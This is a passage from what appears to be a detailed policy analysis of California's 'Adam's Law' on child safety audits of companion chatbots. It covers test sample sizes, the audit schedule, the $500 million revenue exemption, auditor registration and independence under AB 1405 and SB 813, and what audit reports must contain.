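| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

If 100,000 children each had one conversation a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about ten harmful replies daily. But if Marlow had run 300 trials and found no failures, it could have ruled out only failure rates above about 1%.

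The published studies are much too small to find such failures in any one product. Mock and colleagues' 32,555 conversations include about 900 for each chatbot under each set of instructions, and those 900 share 106 starting scenarios, so they are not fully independent. KORA ran four conversations per risk on each app, so an app that fails in more than half of such conversations could still pass all four.

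Proving that a repair worked is even harder. An operator would need roughly 470,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update halved a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

Scoring errors add to the burden. Among 30,000 conversations, an operator should expect about three with the harmful reply. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones would add about 300 false alarms. People could read those transcripts, but missed harms are worse because nobody would know which of the remaining conversations to reread.

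It makes sense to concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose 1 conversation in 500 involves a crisis and the chatbot responds harmfully in 1 crisis in 20. The overall rate of harmful responses is again 1 in 10,000, but a tester who simulates only crises needs 59 conversations to have the same 95% chance of seeing a failure. By the same calculation, a product that detected all of 59 clear disclosures would have enough evidence to support the claim that it meets Common Sense Media's current minimum, a 95% detection rate.

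This shortcut works only for dangers that the tester has thought of. It also produces a failure rate only for crises, and the operator needs logs showing how often crises occur to convert that into a rate for all children. For very rare harms, an operator will probably need both tests and logs, and it should report the number of tests along with any claim that it found nothing.

### Matching the methods to the four covered harms

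| Covered harm | Most useful tests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or financial | Scripted requests for dangerous help, long crisis conversations, and test accounts that watch for pressure to spend | The worst outcomes are rare, and few tests examine money |
| Severe psychological or emotional | Conversations over many sessions, usage logs, and studies that follow children for months | No agreed measure of dependence or severity |
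| Privacy intrusion | Testers who volunteer personal details, plus inspection of how the company stores and shares them | A conversation cannot show where the data goes |
| Unlawful discrimination | Matched conversations that differ only in a trait such as ethnicity or disability | Small differences in treatment require large samples |

No single benchmark covers everything in the table. None of Mock and colleagues' 22 criteria directly addresses financial loss, privacy or discrimination, and Liao and colleagues tested only conversations about suicide.

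Privacy failures are among the easiest to provoke. Ten of the 11 apps in KORA's test accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without cautioning the child. Whether that becomes a "highly offensive" intrusion depends on what the company does with the information, so the tester has to examine its databases and contracts as well as its chatbot. Herlin reports that models do best on tests of bias and hate, but a chatbot that refuses every hateful request can still discriminate, for example by giving poorer career advice to a disabled teenager.

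Emotional dependence is the hardest harm to measure because researchers do not agree on what to count. Mock and colleagues score whether the chatbot encourages dependence and whether it helps to reduce it, while OpenAI's estimate concerns signs of dependence in users. A lonely child could come to rely on a chatbot that avoids every suspect phrase, and another child might hardly care about one that is clumsily affectionate. Neither approach establishes that a child suffered the "severe" harm in the statute. Showing this would take long studies of real children, and researchers could not ethically assign some of them to a chatbot they believed to be dangerous.

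Even when companies use the same method, they can choose how to report the results. With the teen-safety instruction, Mock and colleagues classed 15% of results on emotional dependence as failures and another 67% as only partly adequate. A company could report these same results as a 15% failure rate or say that 82% fell short.

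## When an audit is due and which companies are exempt

Section 21814 of the Business and Professions Code sets the audit schedule. The legislature wrote two versions, one to apply if AB 1405 became law and one if it did not. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists AB 1405 among the session's new laws, so the first version applies. The deadlines and the revenue exemption are the same in both.

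An operator that is not exempt needs an audit:

- by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot first becomes available to the public, whichever is later
- every two years after the first audit
- before it releases a substantial modification (an update that materially changes the chatbot) if the risk assessment shows an increased risk to children

Because the later date applies, a chatbot that launches in March 2028 can run for about nine months before its first audit is due, although it needs a risk assessment before launch. A chatbot that launches in 2029 or later needs both the assessment and the audit before launch. Before launch, an auditor can check that the company has written its policies, but not whether staff follow them once children are using the product.

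Operators have little reason to finish early, because the second audit is due two years after the first. A company that completes its first audit in January 2028 must complete the next by January 2030, while one that waits until December 2028 has until December 2030. Many audits will probably fall in the last months of 2028, just before the rule that only registered auditors may do the work takes effect.

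The extra audit for risky updates seems to apply only after an operator has had its first audit, because the sentence that creates it begins "After an initial child safety audit is performed". The fictional Marlow could release its memory feature in late 2027 without an auditor, even though the feature still encouraged more emotional reliance after the company's fixes than the version without memory.

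It is also unclear whether an extra audit restarts the two-year clock. The section introduces the extra audit with "except that", which suggests that the audit changes the regular timetable, but it gives no new date. In CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter opposing an earlier version of the bill, business groups complained that European audit rules had put companies in a "continuous loop of auditing". A two-year cycle is less demanding, but an operator that often releases riskier features could still face continuous audits if the clock does not restart.

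### The incentive to find no increased risk

The operator writes the risk assessment that determines whether the operator must pay for an extra audit and delay the release. The operator can therefore avoid both by describing an increase in risk vaguely.

An operator can avoid the finding without lying. It must summarise the test results for the chatbot it is about to release, but no clause requires it to run the same tests on the old version. Without that comparison, the assessment may not show an increase. An increase can also go undetected if the tests are small. If an update doubles the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 2%, an operator that tests each version with 300 conversations has less than a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would need about 2,300 conversations with each version to raise that chance to 80%.

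The section does not specify whether to measure the increase before or after mitigation. If Marlow's fixes had returned emotional reliance to its earlier level, the company could have argued that the feature, as released, added no risk. That argument would depend on whether the fixes worked, which is a good reason to have someone independent check them. The section is clearer about trade-offs. It refers to "an increased child safety risk", so a rise in one risk should be enough, even if the update lowers another.

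The incentive is weaker because the next regular auditor can ask to see the assessment and prosecutors can seek penalties for each affected child. However, it would be hard to prove that a company deliberately kept its tests small, or to identify which children a missing audit "affected".

One clear advantage of the trigger is that an operator can release a repair that lowers the risk without waiting for an auditor. The legislature could have kept that advantage and weakened the incentive by listing changes that always need an audit, such as a new memory feature, whatever the operator's own tests found. That would have led to some unnecessary audits.

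### One audit for several chatbots or several laws

An operator may use a single audit for a set of comparable chatbots. The statute does not define "comparable" here either, but the word could reasonably cover a wider group for audits than for risk assessments. If two very different characters share staff, filters and a crisis protocol, an auditor of internal controls would examine much the same evidence for each.

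If each character counts as a separate chatbot, then from 2029 each one needs an audit before it appears, which would be unworkable for a platform that adds dozens a day. The single-audit rule solves this only if an audit can cover characters added later, which the text does not address. Allowing this would be sensible as long as the new characters run under the controls that the auditor examined.

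An independent audit made to comply with another law also counts if its scope is substantially similar. This will help operators little at first. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes Adam's Law as the only US law that requires child safety audits of companion chatbots. Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028, but these check compliance with the state's rules on frontier AI frameworks, which concern the most advanced models (DLA Piper, 2026). California's cybersecurity audits cover matters such as encryption and access controls (*Mark Your Calendars*, 2026). A child safety auditor might reuse some of that evidence, but neither audit could replace the one that Adam's Law requires. The provision would become more useful if other states copied the law, because one audit could then satisfy several states' laws.

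### The $500 million exemption

Until 1 January 2032, section 21814 does not apply to an operator that had less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The test counts the operator's revenue from all sources, so a large retailer with a little-used chatbot for teenagers would need an audit, while a company whose only product is a chatbot popular with children might not.

The test repeats every year, so a company can move in and out of the exemption. For the first deadline, 1 January 2029, the test covers calendar year 2028, which ends the day before. A company near the threshold would therefore have to arrange its audit before it knew whether it needed one.

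The $500 million threshold is also hard to apply to corporate groups. Adam's Law mentions only the operator's own revenue, so a group with billions in sales could argue that its operator is the small subsidiary that runs the chatbot. A prosecutor could answer that the parent company also makes the chatbot available, especially if it carries the parent's brand. Illinois uses the same threshold but adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

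Skadden adds that California and New York use the same revenue figure in their laws on frontier models. Revenue is a fair guide to the danger of those models because the most advanced ones are very expensive to train. But a companion app can rent its model from another company, so an app with low sales can pose just as much risk to a lonely 14-year-old.

### Which companies are on each side

McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* expects the Illinois law, with its $500 million threshold, to reach OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta's annual revenue is well over $100 billion and Snap's is several billion, so both are also far above the threshold.

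The specialist apps probably fall below the $500 million threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) names Replika, Character.AI and Nomi as products marketed for friendship, romance and similar needs. Character.AI had more than 20 million users in 2025, according to the California Legislature. To reach $500 million in a year, it would have needed about $25 per user, or $500 per paying user if one in twenty paid. An app that charged $20 a month would need about 2.1 million year-round subscribers.

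The table assumes that each company's chatbot meets the legal definition of a companion chatbot and that its policy on teenagers does not change.

| Company | Revenue above $500 million? | Admits under-18s? | Audit due by 1 January 2029? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Snap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
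| Character.AI | Probably not | No, under a ban announced in 2025 | No |
| Replika and Nomi | Probably not | Makes no difference while revenue is below the line | Probably not |

### Cost and danger

American Innovators Network, a group that represents startups and developers, told the Assembly committee that audits would be disproportionately expensive for startups. CalChamber reports that companies have spent millions of dollars on outside fees for audits under European laws such as the Digital Services Act, partly because few auditors are qualified. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of a company's annual revenue if it has $500 million in revenue, but 40% if it has $5 million. A small app would presumably pay less than a giant platform, but its auditor would still have to check the same list of legal duties.

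The law exempts the kind of app that gives most cause for concern. In the Singaporean government study of conversations about suicide, Replika did far worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 100 such apps in active use worldwide, and notes that nobody has an objective count of the operators in California. Until 2032 the audits may reach only a handful of products, but those few probably account for most of children's conversations with chatbots.

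The cost of an audit is a good reason to exempt startups, but it does not justify a threshold as high as $500 million. The same $2 million audit would cost a company with $400 million in revenue 0.5% of that revenue. A threshold based on the number of child users would have matched the risk more closely. California's cybersecurity audit rules include a similar test, which covers businesses with revenue above $26.6 million that handle the personal information of at least 250,000 people or households.

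### Services that exclude children

Adults-only services of any size do not need risk assessments or audits, because a covered harm must result from a child's use of the chatbot. A service that actually has no child users has no such harm to assess.

Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it does not allow users under 18. This slightly overstates the exemption, because Anthropic must still establish its users' ages and publish how it does so.

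No independent auditor checks whether the exclusion works, which is a weakness. A company that admits teenagers must have its age checks audited along with its other controls, but a company that relies entirely on its age checks does not. Public prosecutors can still act if the checks are inadequate. They could also argue that a company "allows" child users if it knows many get through and does little about it. A ban that exists only in the terms of service should not be enough, since the age assurance section requires operators to do more than ask.

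The exemption also gives companies a reason to shut teenagers out, which is what Newsom feared when he vetoed AB 1064. Excluding teenagers may be the cheapest way for a specialist app to comply if few of them pay for it. This protects the teenagers who leave, unless they move to a worse app that doesn't check users' ages.

### Operators that skip age checks

An operator may give every user the children's protections instead of determining ages. It is unclear whether that operator must still complete risk assessments and audits, because most of the law covers only companies that admit children "once age has been determined" under section 21811. An operator that treats everyone as a child has not, in the ordinary sense, determined anyone's age.

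Read literally, the phrase exempts such an operator from both duties. The operator would still have to comply with section 21811, which applies to every operator and sets out protections such as the crisis protocol, default settings, barred behaviours and data limits. That section does not include risk assessments or audits.

There are good arguments against this reading. Section 21811 includes the choice to protect everyone, so treating all users as children is arguably a way of settling their age under that section. The missing items can also be explained, because the list covers protections that an operator must extend from children to adults, and individual users don't receive audits. The literal reading would also have the strange result of requiring an audit from a company that knows which of its users are 13 but not from one that never found out. Eichen and Leong describe assessments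 and audits as duties of platforms that allow children as users, which these operators do.

A court would probably prefer the broader reading, but it would have to explain what the phrase "once age has been determined" adds. To be safe, an operator should do the risk assessment and, if it is large enough, the audit.

Few large companies are likely to choose this option. Until the company had actual knowledge that a user was an adult, its chatbot could not remember that user's earlier conversations, and the user could chat for only two hours a day. The option suits a product like a browser-based homework helper. If the operator of such a product is small, it is exempt from audits until 2032 either way, so for the first few years the ambiguity will matter mostly for risk assessments.

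### Three operators compared

Suppose that three fictional companies all check their users' ages. Marlow admits teenagers and has annual revenue of $2 billion. Tansy also admits teenagers but earns $40 million a year. Corvane earns $900 million a year from a chatbot for adults only.

| Date | Marlow | Tansy | Corvane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Age assurance duty begins | Age assurance duty begins | Age assurance duty begins |
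| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments begin, along with most protections | Same as Marlow | Must publish a description of its age checks |
| Late 2027 | Adds memory after a risk assessment, with no audit | No change | No change |
| November 2028 | Completes its first audit | Exempt | No audit |
| March 2030 | Adds voice calls; its assessment shows increased risk, so an audit comes first | Adds voice calls after a risk assessment only | Adds voice calls with neither |
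| November 2030 | Has its regular audit, unless the March audit restarted the clock | Exempt | No audit |
| 1 January 2032 | Two-year cycle continues | Exemption ends | No audit |

If Marlow and Tansy added the same voice system from the same supplier in March 2030, only Marlow would have to hire an auditor.

If Corvane decided in 2031 to admit 16-year-olds, the audit rules would apply to it immediately. Its chatbot would have been public for years, so both dates that set the first deadline would have passed. Corvane should therefore complete an audit before it admits the teenagers.

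### What happens to small operators in 2032

Tansy has the same problem, but on a fixed date. The exemption ends on 1 January 2032, and the section sets no new deadline for the companies that lose it. The only deadline for an existing chatbot is 1 January 2029, three years earlier. If the section is read strictly, Tansy would be in breach as soon as the exemption ended unless it had paid for an audit while still exempt.

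On a more lenient reading, the duty begins in 2032 and Tansy has a reasonable time to comply, although the text does not provide for this. Tansy might also argue that it never needs a first audit, because the deadline passed while it was exempt. A court is unlikely to accept this argument, since it would make a temporary exemption permanent for older chatbots. A company that grows past $500 million before 2032 faces the same uncertainty on the following 1 January.

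California avoided this problem in its cybersecurity rules by setting different audit due dates by company size. Brightmine's *California Requires Annual Cybersecurity Audits for Employers with 2026 Annual Gross Revenue* lists due dates of 1 April 2028 for businesses with revenue over $100 million in 2026 and 1 April 2030 for businesses with revenue under $50 million in 2028. The legislature could still add a date of this kind to Adam's Law.

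Without one, careful small operators will all want audits in 2031, and auditors may be scarce. Auditing them could also be harder than auditing a company that has been audited before. Small operators are exempt from the section that requires companies to keep documents for the auditor, so an auditor may find few records from earlier years.

From 2032, the law has no revenue threshold. A two-person startup that wants to offer a companion chatbot to teenagers that year will have to pay for an audit before it has any customers.

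## Who may conduct an audit

The two versions of section 21814 differ mainly in their rules on who may audit. The stand-alone version sets its own rules, while the registry version, printed second, leaves them to AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's act setting up a state registry of AI auditors.

The registry version applies if AB 1405 "is chaptered and takes effect on or before January 1, 2027". The Secretary of State chaptered AB 1405 (filed it as law) as Chapter 178 on 9 September 2026, the day before Newsom signed Adam's Law. CalChamber (2026) says this year's bills become law on 1 January 2027, and nothing in the act's text, as reprinted in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), postpones that date. The registry and the ban on unregistered auditors start in 2029, but this delays only those provisions, not the act itself.

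The stand-alone version applies only if AB 1405 "is not chaptered and does not take effect" by 1 January 2027. Because AB 1405 is already chaptered, that condition cannot be met. If something had delayed AB 1405 past that date, a literal reading would have left neither version in force and California without child safety audits.

### What the registry version leaves out

AB 1405 replaces only some of the stand-alone version's rules on auditors.

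| Subject | Stand-alone version (will not apply) | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | No financial interest between auditor and operator, in either direction | No interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence |
| Pay that depends on the result | Prohibited | No express rule |
| Competence | The auditor needs "demonstrated competence" | The team needs the necessary skills between them |
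| Method | Professional auditing standards | Widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | Prohibited |
| Former employees of the operator | No specific rule | A 12-month bar for those who worked on the subject of the audit |
| Names and conflicts of the audit team | Listed in the audit report | No requirement to list them |
| Signature | Lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury | Auditor signs a statement that the audit followed AB 1405 |

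AB 1405 is the stricter of the two on auditors who check their own work. It does not address pay that depends on the audit's result, but this gap is probably less serious than it looks, because a fee that doubled if the auditor found no problems would surely impair the auditor's objectivity. However, AB 1405 also provides that "reasonable compensation" is not by itself a forbidden interest, and a defence lawyer could cite that provision to justify such a fee. In both versions the operator chooses and pays its own auditor, an arrangement long used in other industries.

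Losing the disclosures matters more. AB 1405 restricts what an operator's former employees may do, but it doesn't require any document to name the people who carried out an audit. The public registry lists firms. An Attorney General who obtained a report could not tell from it whether anyone on the audit team had worked for the operator six months earlier. Illinois's audit law requires disclosure of both the auditors' names and their conflicts of interest, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

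### The perjury clause that will not apply

The lead auditor does not have to certify the results under penalty of perjury, although several summaries still say so. The mistake comes from the official digest printed at the head of the act, which both GovBuddy and CalMatters reproduce. The digest describes the whole bill, including the stand-alone version, which was the only one to contain that requirement.

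One of the operator's officers must attest that the audit summary sent to the Attorney General is accurate, but both versions specify that this attestation is "not under penalty of perjury".

An auditor who knowingly signs a false report could still face a fraud claim, and a registered auditor could lose its registration. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version that expressly banned knowing misrepresentations in audit reports. The enacted text does not include that express ban, but falsifying a report would almost certainly breach the auditor's duty to report findings objectively.

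### Registration

From 1 January 2029, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered AI audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs in order to comply with state law. Adam's Law defines a child safety audit in almost the same words, so the registration rule covers child safety audits.

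AB 1405 does not require any company to have an audit. In July 2026, staff of the Assembly privacy committee wrote that no bill requiring independent audits of AI systems had yet become law in California. This means the legislature created a registry for a kind of work that barely existed. Much of the early work will probably come from Adam's Law.

To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and gives the agency:

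- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations
- a description of itself and its services, in at most 500 words
- a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid

The agency publishes this information, but the auditor may redact trade secrets from the operating procedure. The auditor has 90 days to report any change that makes the published information materially inaccurate or incomplete.

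AB 1405 lets auditors register without passing an examination or meeting any minimum qualification, and it lists no grounds on which the agency could reject a complete application. The registry must carry a prominent notice that registration does not mean the state recommends or endorses the auditor. However, auditors must also display their registration number in their advertising, where parents will not see that notice. An operator could say truthfully that a "state-registered" firm had audited it, but many parents would take that to mean California had checked the firm's work.

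The fee could be substantial. In August 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The fees may cover the full reasonable cost of running the scheme, but no more. If 50 auditors registered and shared that cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a small specialist or a charity might not register unless the legislature funded part of the scheme.

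### Independence

AB 1405 requires a registered AI auditor to refuse an audit if it has any relationship with the operator that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. It also addresses three situations more specifically.

The first is self-review. An auditor may not evaluate anything it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the operator. A consultancy that wrote the crisis protocol for Marlow, the fictional company from the earlier example, could not audit that protocol. A testing company also could not audit a risk assessment it had prepared.

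Repeat audits are harder to classify. Under AB 1405, an auditor is also expected to describe reasonable fixes for the deficiencies it finds, where appropriate. If Marlow adopts a fix and hires the same firm two years later, the firm will be assessing its own recommendation. General advice to test the memory filter every month is probably not material design, but a detailed testing plan that Marlow copied could be.

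AB 1405 also bars a firm from assigning to an audit anyone the operator employed in the previous 12 months in a job with a material part in the subject of the audit. Suppose Marlow's head of child safety leaves in January 2030 to join an audit firm. The firm may still audit Marlow that November, but she may not work on the audit. A former Marlow payroll clerk could join the audit team straight away.

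The rule is weaker for auditors who want to go to work for the operator. Members of the audit team may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the operator while they are working on the audit. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in 2025 would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, to prevent collusion. Under the enacted text, they can apply as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who hopes to do so may be reluctant to write a harsh report.

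### Competence

The people on an audit team must "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialised expertise the subject requires. The rule is sensible for child safety audits because very few people understand internal controls, language models and adolescent psychology all at once, but a firm can put an accountant, an engineer and a clinician on the same team.

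The auditor decides what expertise the audit needs, and nobody checks the team in advance. A firm that sees a child safety audit mainly as a review of paperwork might decide that it does not need a clinician. The agency could set a stricter rule, because AB 1405 allows it to adopt further professional standards on competence and independence.

### The route for licensed accountants

Accountants and accounting firms with a California licence or permit must register like other auditors, but they can follow their profession's rules instead of AB 1405's rules on independence and competence. They must comply with the state's accountancy law and with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct and attestation standards. Attestation is an accountant's formal report on whether someone else's claim is reliable, and the claim need not be about money. Out-of-state accountants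 whom California allows to practise can do the same.

Exempt accountants must still follow their profession's code on independence, which is older and more detailed than AB 1405, and a regulator can revoke an accountant's license for breaking it. The weakness is that the exemption also applies to any standards the agency later adopts under the same provision. If the agency required every child safety audit team to include a specialist in child development, an accounting firm could argue that it met the requirement by following its profession's code. That code requires competence, but accountants wrote it for every kind of engagement, not specifically for chatbots.

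### Complaints and removal from the registry

Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. Auditors may not stop their employees from making such reports or punish them for doing so. TechNet and other trade associations objected that existing law already protects whistleblowers and that a second set of rules would confuse people.

The agency may investigate a complaint but doesn't have to. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. It must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. Complaints about accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy. The drafting is circular because the board investigates only after the agency "determines" that an accountant has broken the rules and notifies the board.

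AB 1405 sets no fines. Removal from the register is a serious penalty for a firm that depends on AI audits for its income, but much less so for one that conducts a few each year alongside its main business. It doesn't threaten someone who never registered, so prosecutors would probably have to use California's general law against unlawful business practices. The operator has more to lose in that case, because an audit by an unregistered auditor may not satisfy Adam's Law.

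The agency must keep misconduct reports for as long as the auditor is registered and for ten years afterwards, but it does not have to publish them. An operator choosing an auditor, or a parent reading about an audit, may therefore see no complaints listed for a firm that has received a dozen.

### Audits completed before 2029

The first audits of existing chatbots are due by 1 January 2029, so nearly all of them will take place before the ban on unregistered auditors begins.

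AB 1405's rules on independence and competence apply to "a registered AI auditor", and the registry need not open before that day. An auditor who finishes in November 2028 may therefore have had no way to register. The stand-alone version, whose rules would have applied from the start, will never take effect. The only other requirements are in professional codes, such as those for accountants, and in Adam's Law itself, which defines a child safety audit as the work of an "independent third-party auditor" but does not define "independent".

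Suppose the consultancy that wrote Marlow's crisis protocol in 2027 offers to audit it in 2028. From 2029 this would clearly be illegal, but in 2028 it depends on how a court interprets the word "independent". The stronger argument is that the legislature left out detailed independence rules because it expected AB 1405 to supply them, so AB 1405 is the best guide to the word's meaning. The consultancy could reply that the legislature had such rules in front of it and chose a version without them. A court would probably reject that reply, at least in a case as blatant as a firm auditing its own work. It is harder to predict how a court would treat an auditor who had been an employee of the operator until 11 months earlier.

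Under another clause in AB 1405, the act must not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" an audit under any other law that "becomes operative prior to the effective dates of this chapter". This cannot be read as permanently exempting child safety audits from the registry, because the legislature made the registry version of section 21814 depend on AB 1405. The wording could allow that reading if the effective dates include 1 January 2029, since the audit section of Adam's Law comes into force two years earlier. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated summary of a hearing, reports an amendment to clarify that the bill did not interfere with "existing" audit requirements. This suggests the clause was meant only to protect audit rules older than AB 1405.

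The agency could close much of the gap by opening the registry early. AB 1405 requires it to do so "no later than" 1 January 2029, so it could accept auditors in the first half of 2028. Registration would still be voluntary that year, but operators could choose to hire only registered firms. If the agency waits until the last day, a chatbot due to launch in the first week of January 2029 may have no registered auditor to conduct the audit it needs before launch.

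Operators can act without waiting for the agency. A careful one would write AB 1405's independence rules into its 2028 audit contract, along with a ban on pay that depends on the result and a list of the audit team's conflicts of interest. This would cost very little, and it would be good evidence if a prosecutor later questioned the audit's independence.

### Independent verification organizations

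Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, on the same day as AB 1405. SB 813 creates a second designation for AI auditors, the independent verification organization. The Government Operations Agency will grant this designation to auditors who have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing which measurements to use. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and application requirements and develop procedures for suspending an organization or ending its designation.

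Designation should be considerably stronger evidence of an organization's qualifications than registration, because applicants must demonstrate those qualifications and the agency decides whether they meet its criteria. Unlike AB 1405, SB 813 also requires that any payment an organization accepts from the company it assesses be at market rates and on terms that don't depend on the result.

These organizations have no required role in child safety audits. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides that the act does not require any company to hire one or undergo an audit. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary. GovBuddy's summary still describes a new state commission on AI safety, which the legislature removed before passing the bill.

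A designated organization could still conduct a child safety audit if an operator hired it. From 2029, it would also have to register under AB 1405, which does not exempt designated organizations. An auditor registered under AB 1405 does not need to be designated to conduct an audit.

Verification organizations under SB 813 may be more useful for testing chatbots than for auditing companies, because an audit under Adam's Law concerns internal controls, while SB 813 concerns the risks of the AI system itself. Marlow could hire a verification organization to run the simulated conversations for its risk assessment, then hire a different firm to audit its controls. The auditor would have better evidence than if Marlow had tested its own product. The same organization could not do both jobs after 2028, because it would be reviewing its own work.

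### Who could do the work

Accounting firms are the most obvious candidates, because their staff test internal controls for a living and AB 1405 already gives them a way to qualify for this work. But they generally lack experience of how a chatbot can harm a child. An accountant can confirm that Marlow has a crisis protocol, that a named manager is responsible for it and that staff followed it in 40 sampled cases, but a clinician is needed to judge whether the chatbot's replies in those cases were safe.

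The large firms also have many business ties to technology companies. A company the size of Google or Meta is likely to buy tax advice, consulting or software services from several of them, and each relationship could count against a firm's independence. The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists the accounting firm EY among the trade group's members, alongside OpenAI and Microsoft. Shared membership would probably not disqualify EY from auditing OpenAI, but the stand-alone version's disclosure rule might have revealed this kind of tie.

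Specialist AI auditors know more about testing models. *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025) announced the support of one such firm, which stands to gain customers from AB 1405. Specialist firms tend to be small, so a single audit of a giant operator could bring in a large part of a firm's annual income. A firm that depends so heavily on one client would find it hard to give that client bad news. AB 1405 does not clearly address this problem, since it allows reasonable pay for an audit regardless of how much the auditor depends on it.

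Child safety organisations understand the harms best, but they have less experience of examining a company's records and lines of responsibility, which makes up most of an audit under the law. Some also have awkward ties to the industry. Common Sense Media, for example, would struggle to present itself as OpenAI's independent auditor after the two worked together on a ballot measure.

The best arrangement is probably a mixed team, in which an accounting firm or a specialist leads the audit and brings in clinicians and experienced testers. AB 1405 allows this because its competence test applies to the team collectively. Child safety organisations could also contribute this way without taking on an entire audit, though the independence rules would still apply to the people they sent.

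There should be enough auditors for the handful of large operators that face the first deadline, although Illinois's annual audits will add to the demand and conflicts of interest will rule out some firms. The audit market will have had several years to grow by the time small operators lose their exemption.

### Whether the field is ready

The main objection to AB 1405 was that AI auditing is too immature to regulate in this way. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, CalChamber, TechNet and two other trade associations called the field "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to be certified professionals who work to clear standards and face consequences for misconduct. The Business Software Alliance also complained of a lack of audit standards, conduct rules and resources, and saw no guarantee that the field would be ready by 2027.

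Both groups were commenting on earlier versions of the bill. The legislature has since moved the start of registration from 2027 to 2029, added rules on self-review and competence, and given accountants a route based on their profession's standards. These changes address much of the complaint about conduct but do less to ensure consistency. The California Board of Accountancy warned in 2025 that the bill would lead to differences in who performed audits and how, and accountants and other auditors will indeed work under separate rules.

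The Business Software Alliance preferred impact assessments, in which a company examines the risks of its own product. Adam's Law already requires similar risk assessments, but they cannot replace an audit because the operator has an incentive to find no added risk. The alliance also argued that international bodies should write AI standards. This is a weaker objection to the enacted text, which directs auditors to use widely recognised standards and creates none of its own.

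Supporters replied that the field would not mature on its own. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, expected new audit requirements to draw people into auditing and thought a registry would help companies find them. TechEquity Action argued that AB 1405 would help standardise auditing practices. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited a 2024 federal report that recommended auditors "show their work" where no agreed standards exist. The published operating procedures partly follow that recommendation.

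OpenAI, which will have to pay for audits under Adam's Law, was a member of the Business Software Alliance when the alliance opposed AB 1405 in August 2025. But a year later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane announced the company's support for AB 1405, SB 813 and Adam's Law. This support makes sense because a company that must buy audits benefits if the public trusts the people who conduct them.

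The supporters are probably right that few people will develop methods for auditing companion chatbots until somebody has to pay for such audits. The legislature also allowed more than two years before the first deadline. But the final laws do not solve a problem the objectors identified, which is that no one has the job of writing a standard for child safety audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that safety audits are most effective when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations.

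The Government Operations Agency may regulate how auditors behave, but it has no duty to decide what a good child safety audit looks like. An earlier draft of Adam's Law gave that job to the Attorney General, who was to adopt audit regulations by 2028, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The commission in the earlier SB 813 would have set standards for compliance with state law. Neither proposal remains, so two honest, competent and registered auditors could examine the same chatbot's measures against excessive flattery and disagree about whether those measures are reasonable.

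## What the audit examines and who sees the results

Adam's Law specifies what auditors must report, but not how they must examine an operator. The registry version of section 21814, which GovBuddy reproduces, requires a report on whether the operator has "established and adhered to" policies and practices that comply with the law. An operator that wrote a sound crisis protocol but never trained its staff to use it would meet the "established" requirement but not the "adhered to" requirement.

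### The five parts of the report

The report must contain:

1. a description of the operator's policies and practices for each requirement in the law
2. a description of the measures it took against the risks of covered harm, with documentation of the tests of whether they work
3. descriptions of its internal controls, policies and practices for the child protections and for the limits on data and advertising
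4. any material deviations from the law's requirements, with an explanation
5. a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including how it designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for them

The first part is the broadest, covering the age checks, the risk assessment, the published child safety policy and the records that an operator must keep after a child seriously self-harms. If the fictional Marlow had released an update without a risk assessment, the auditor would need to find out how the company decided that the update was not a substantial modification.

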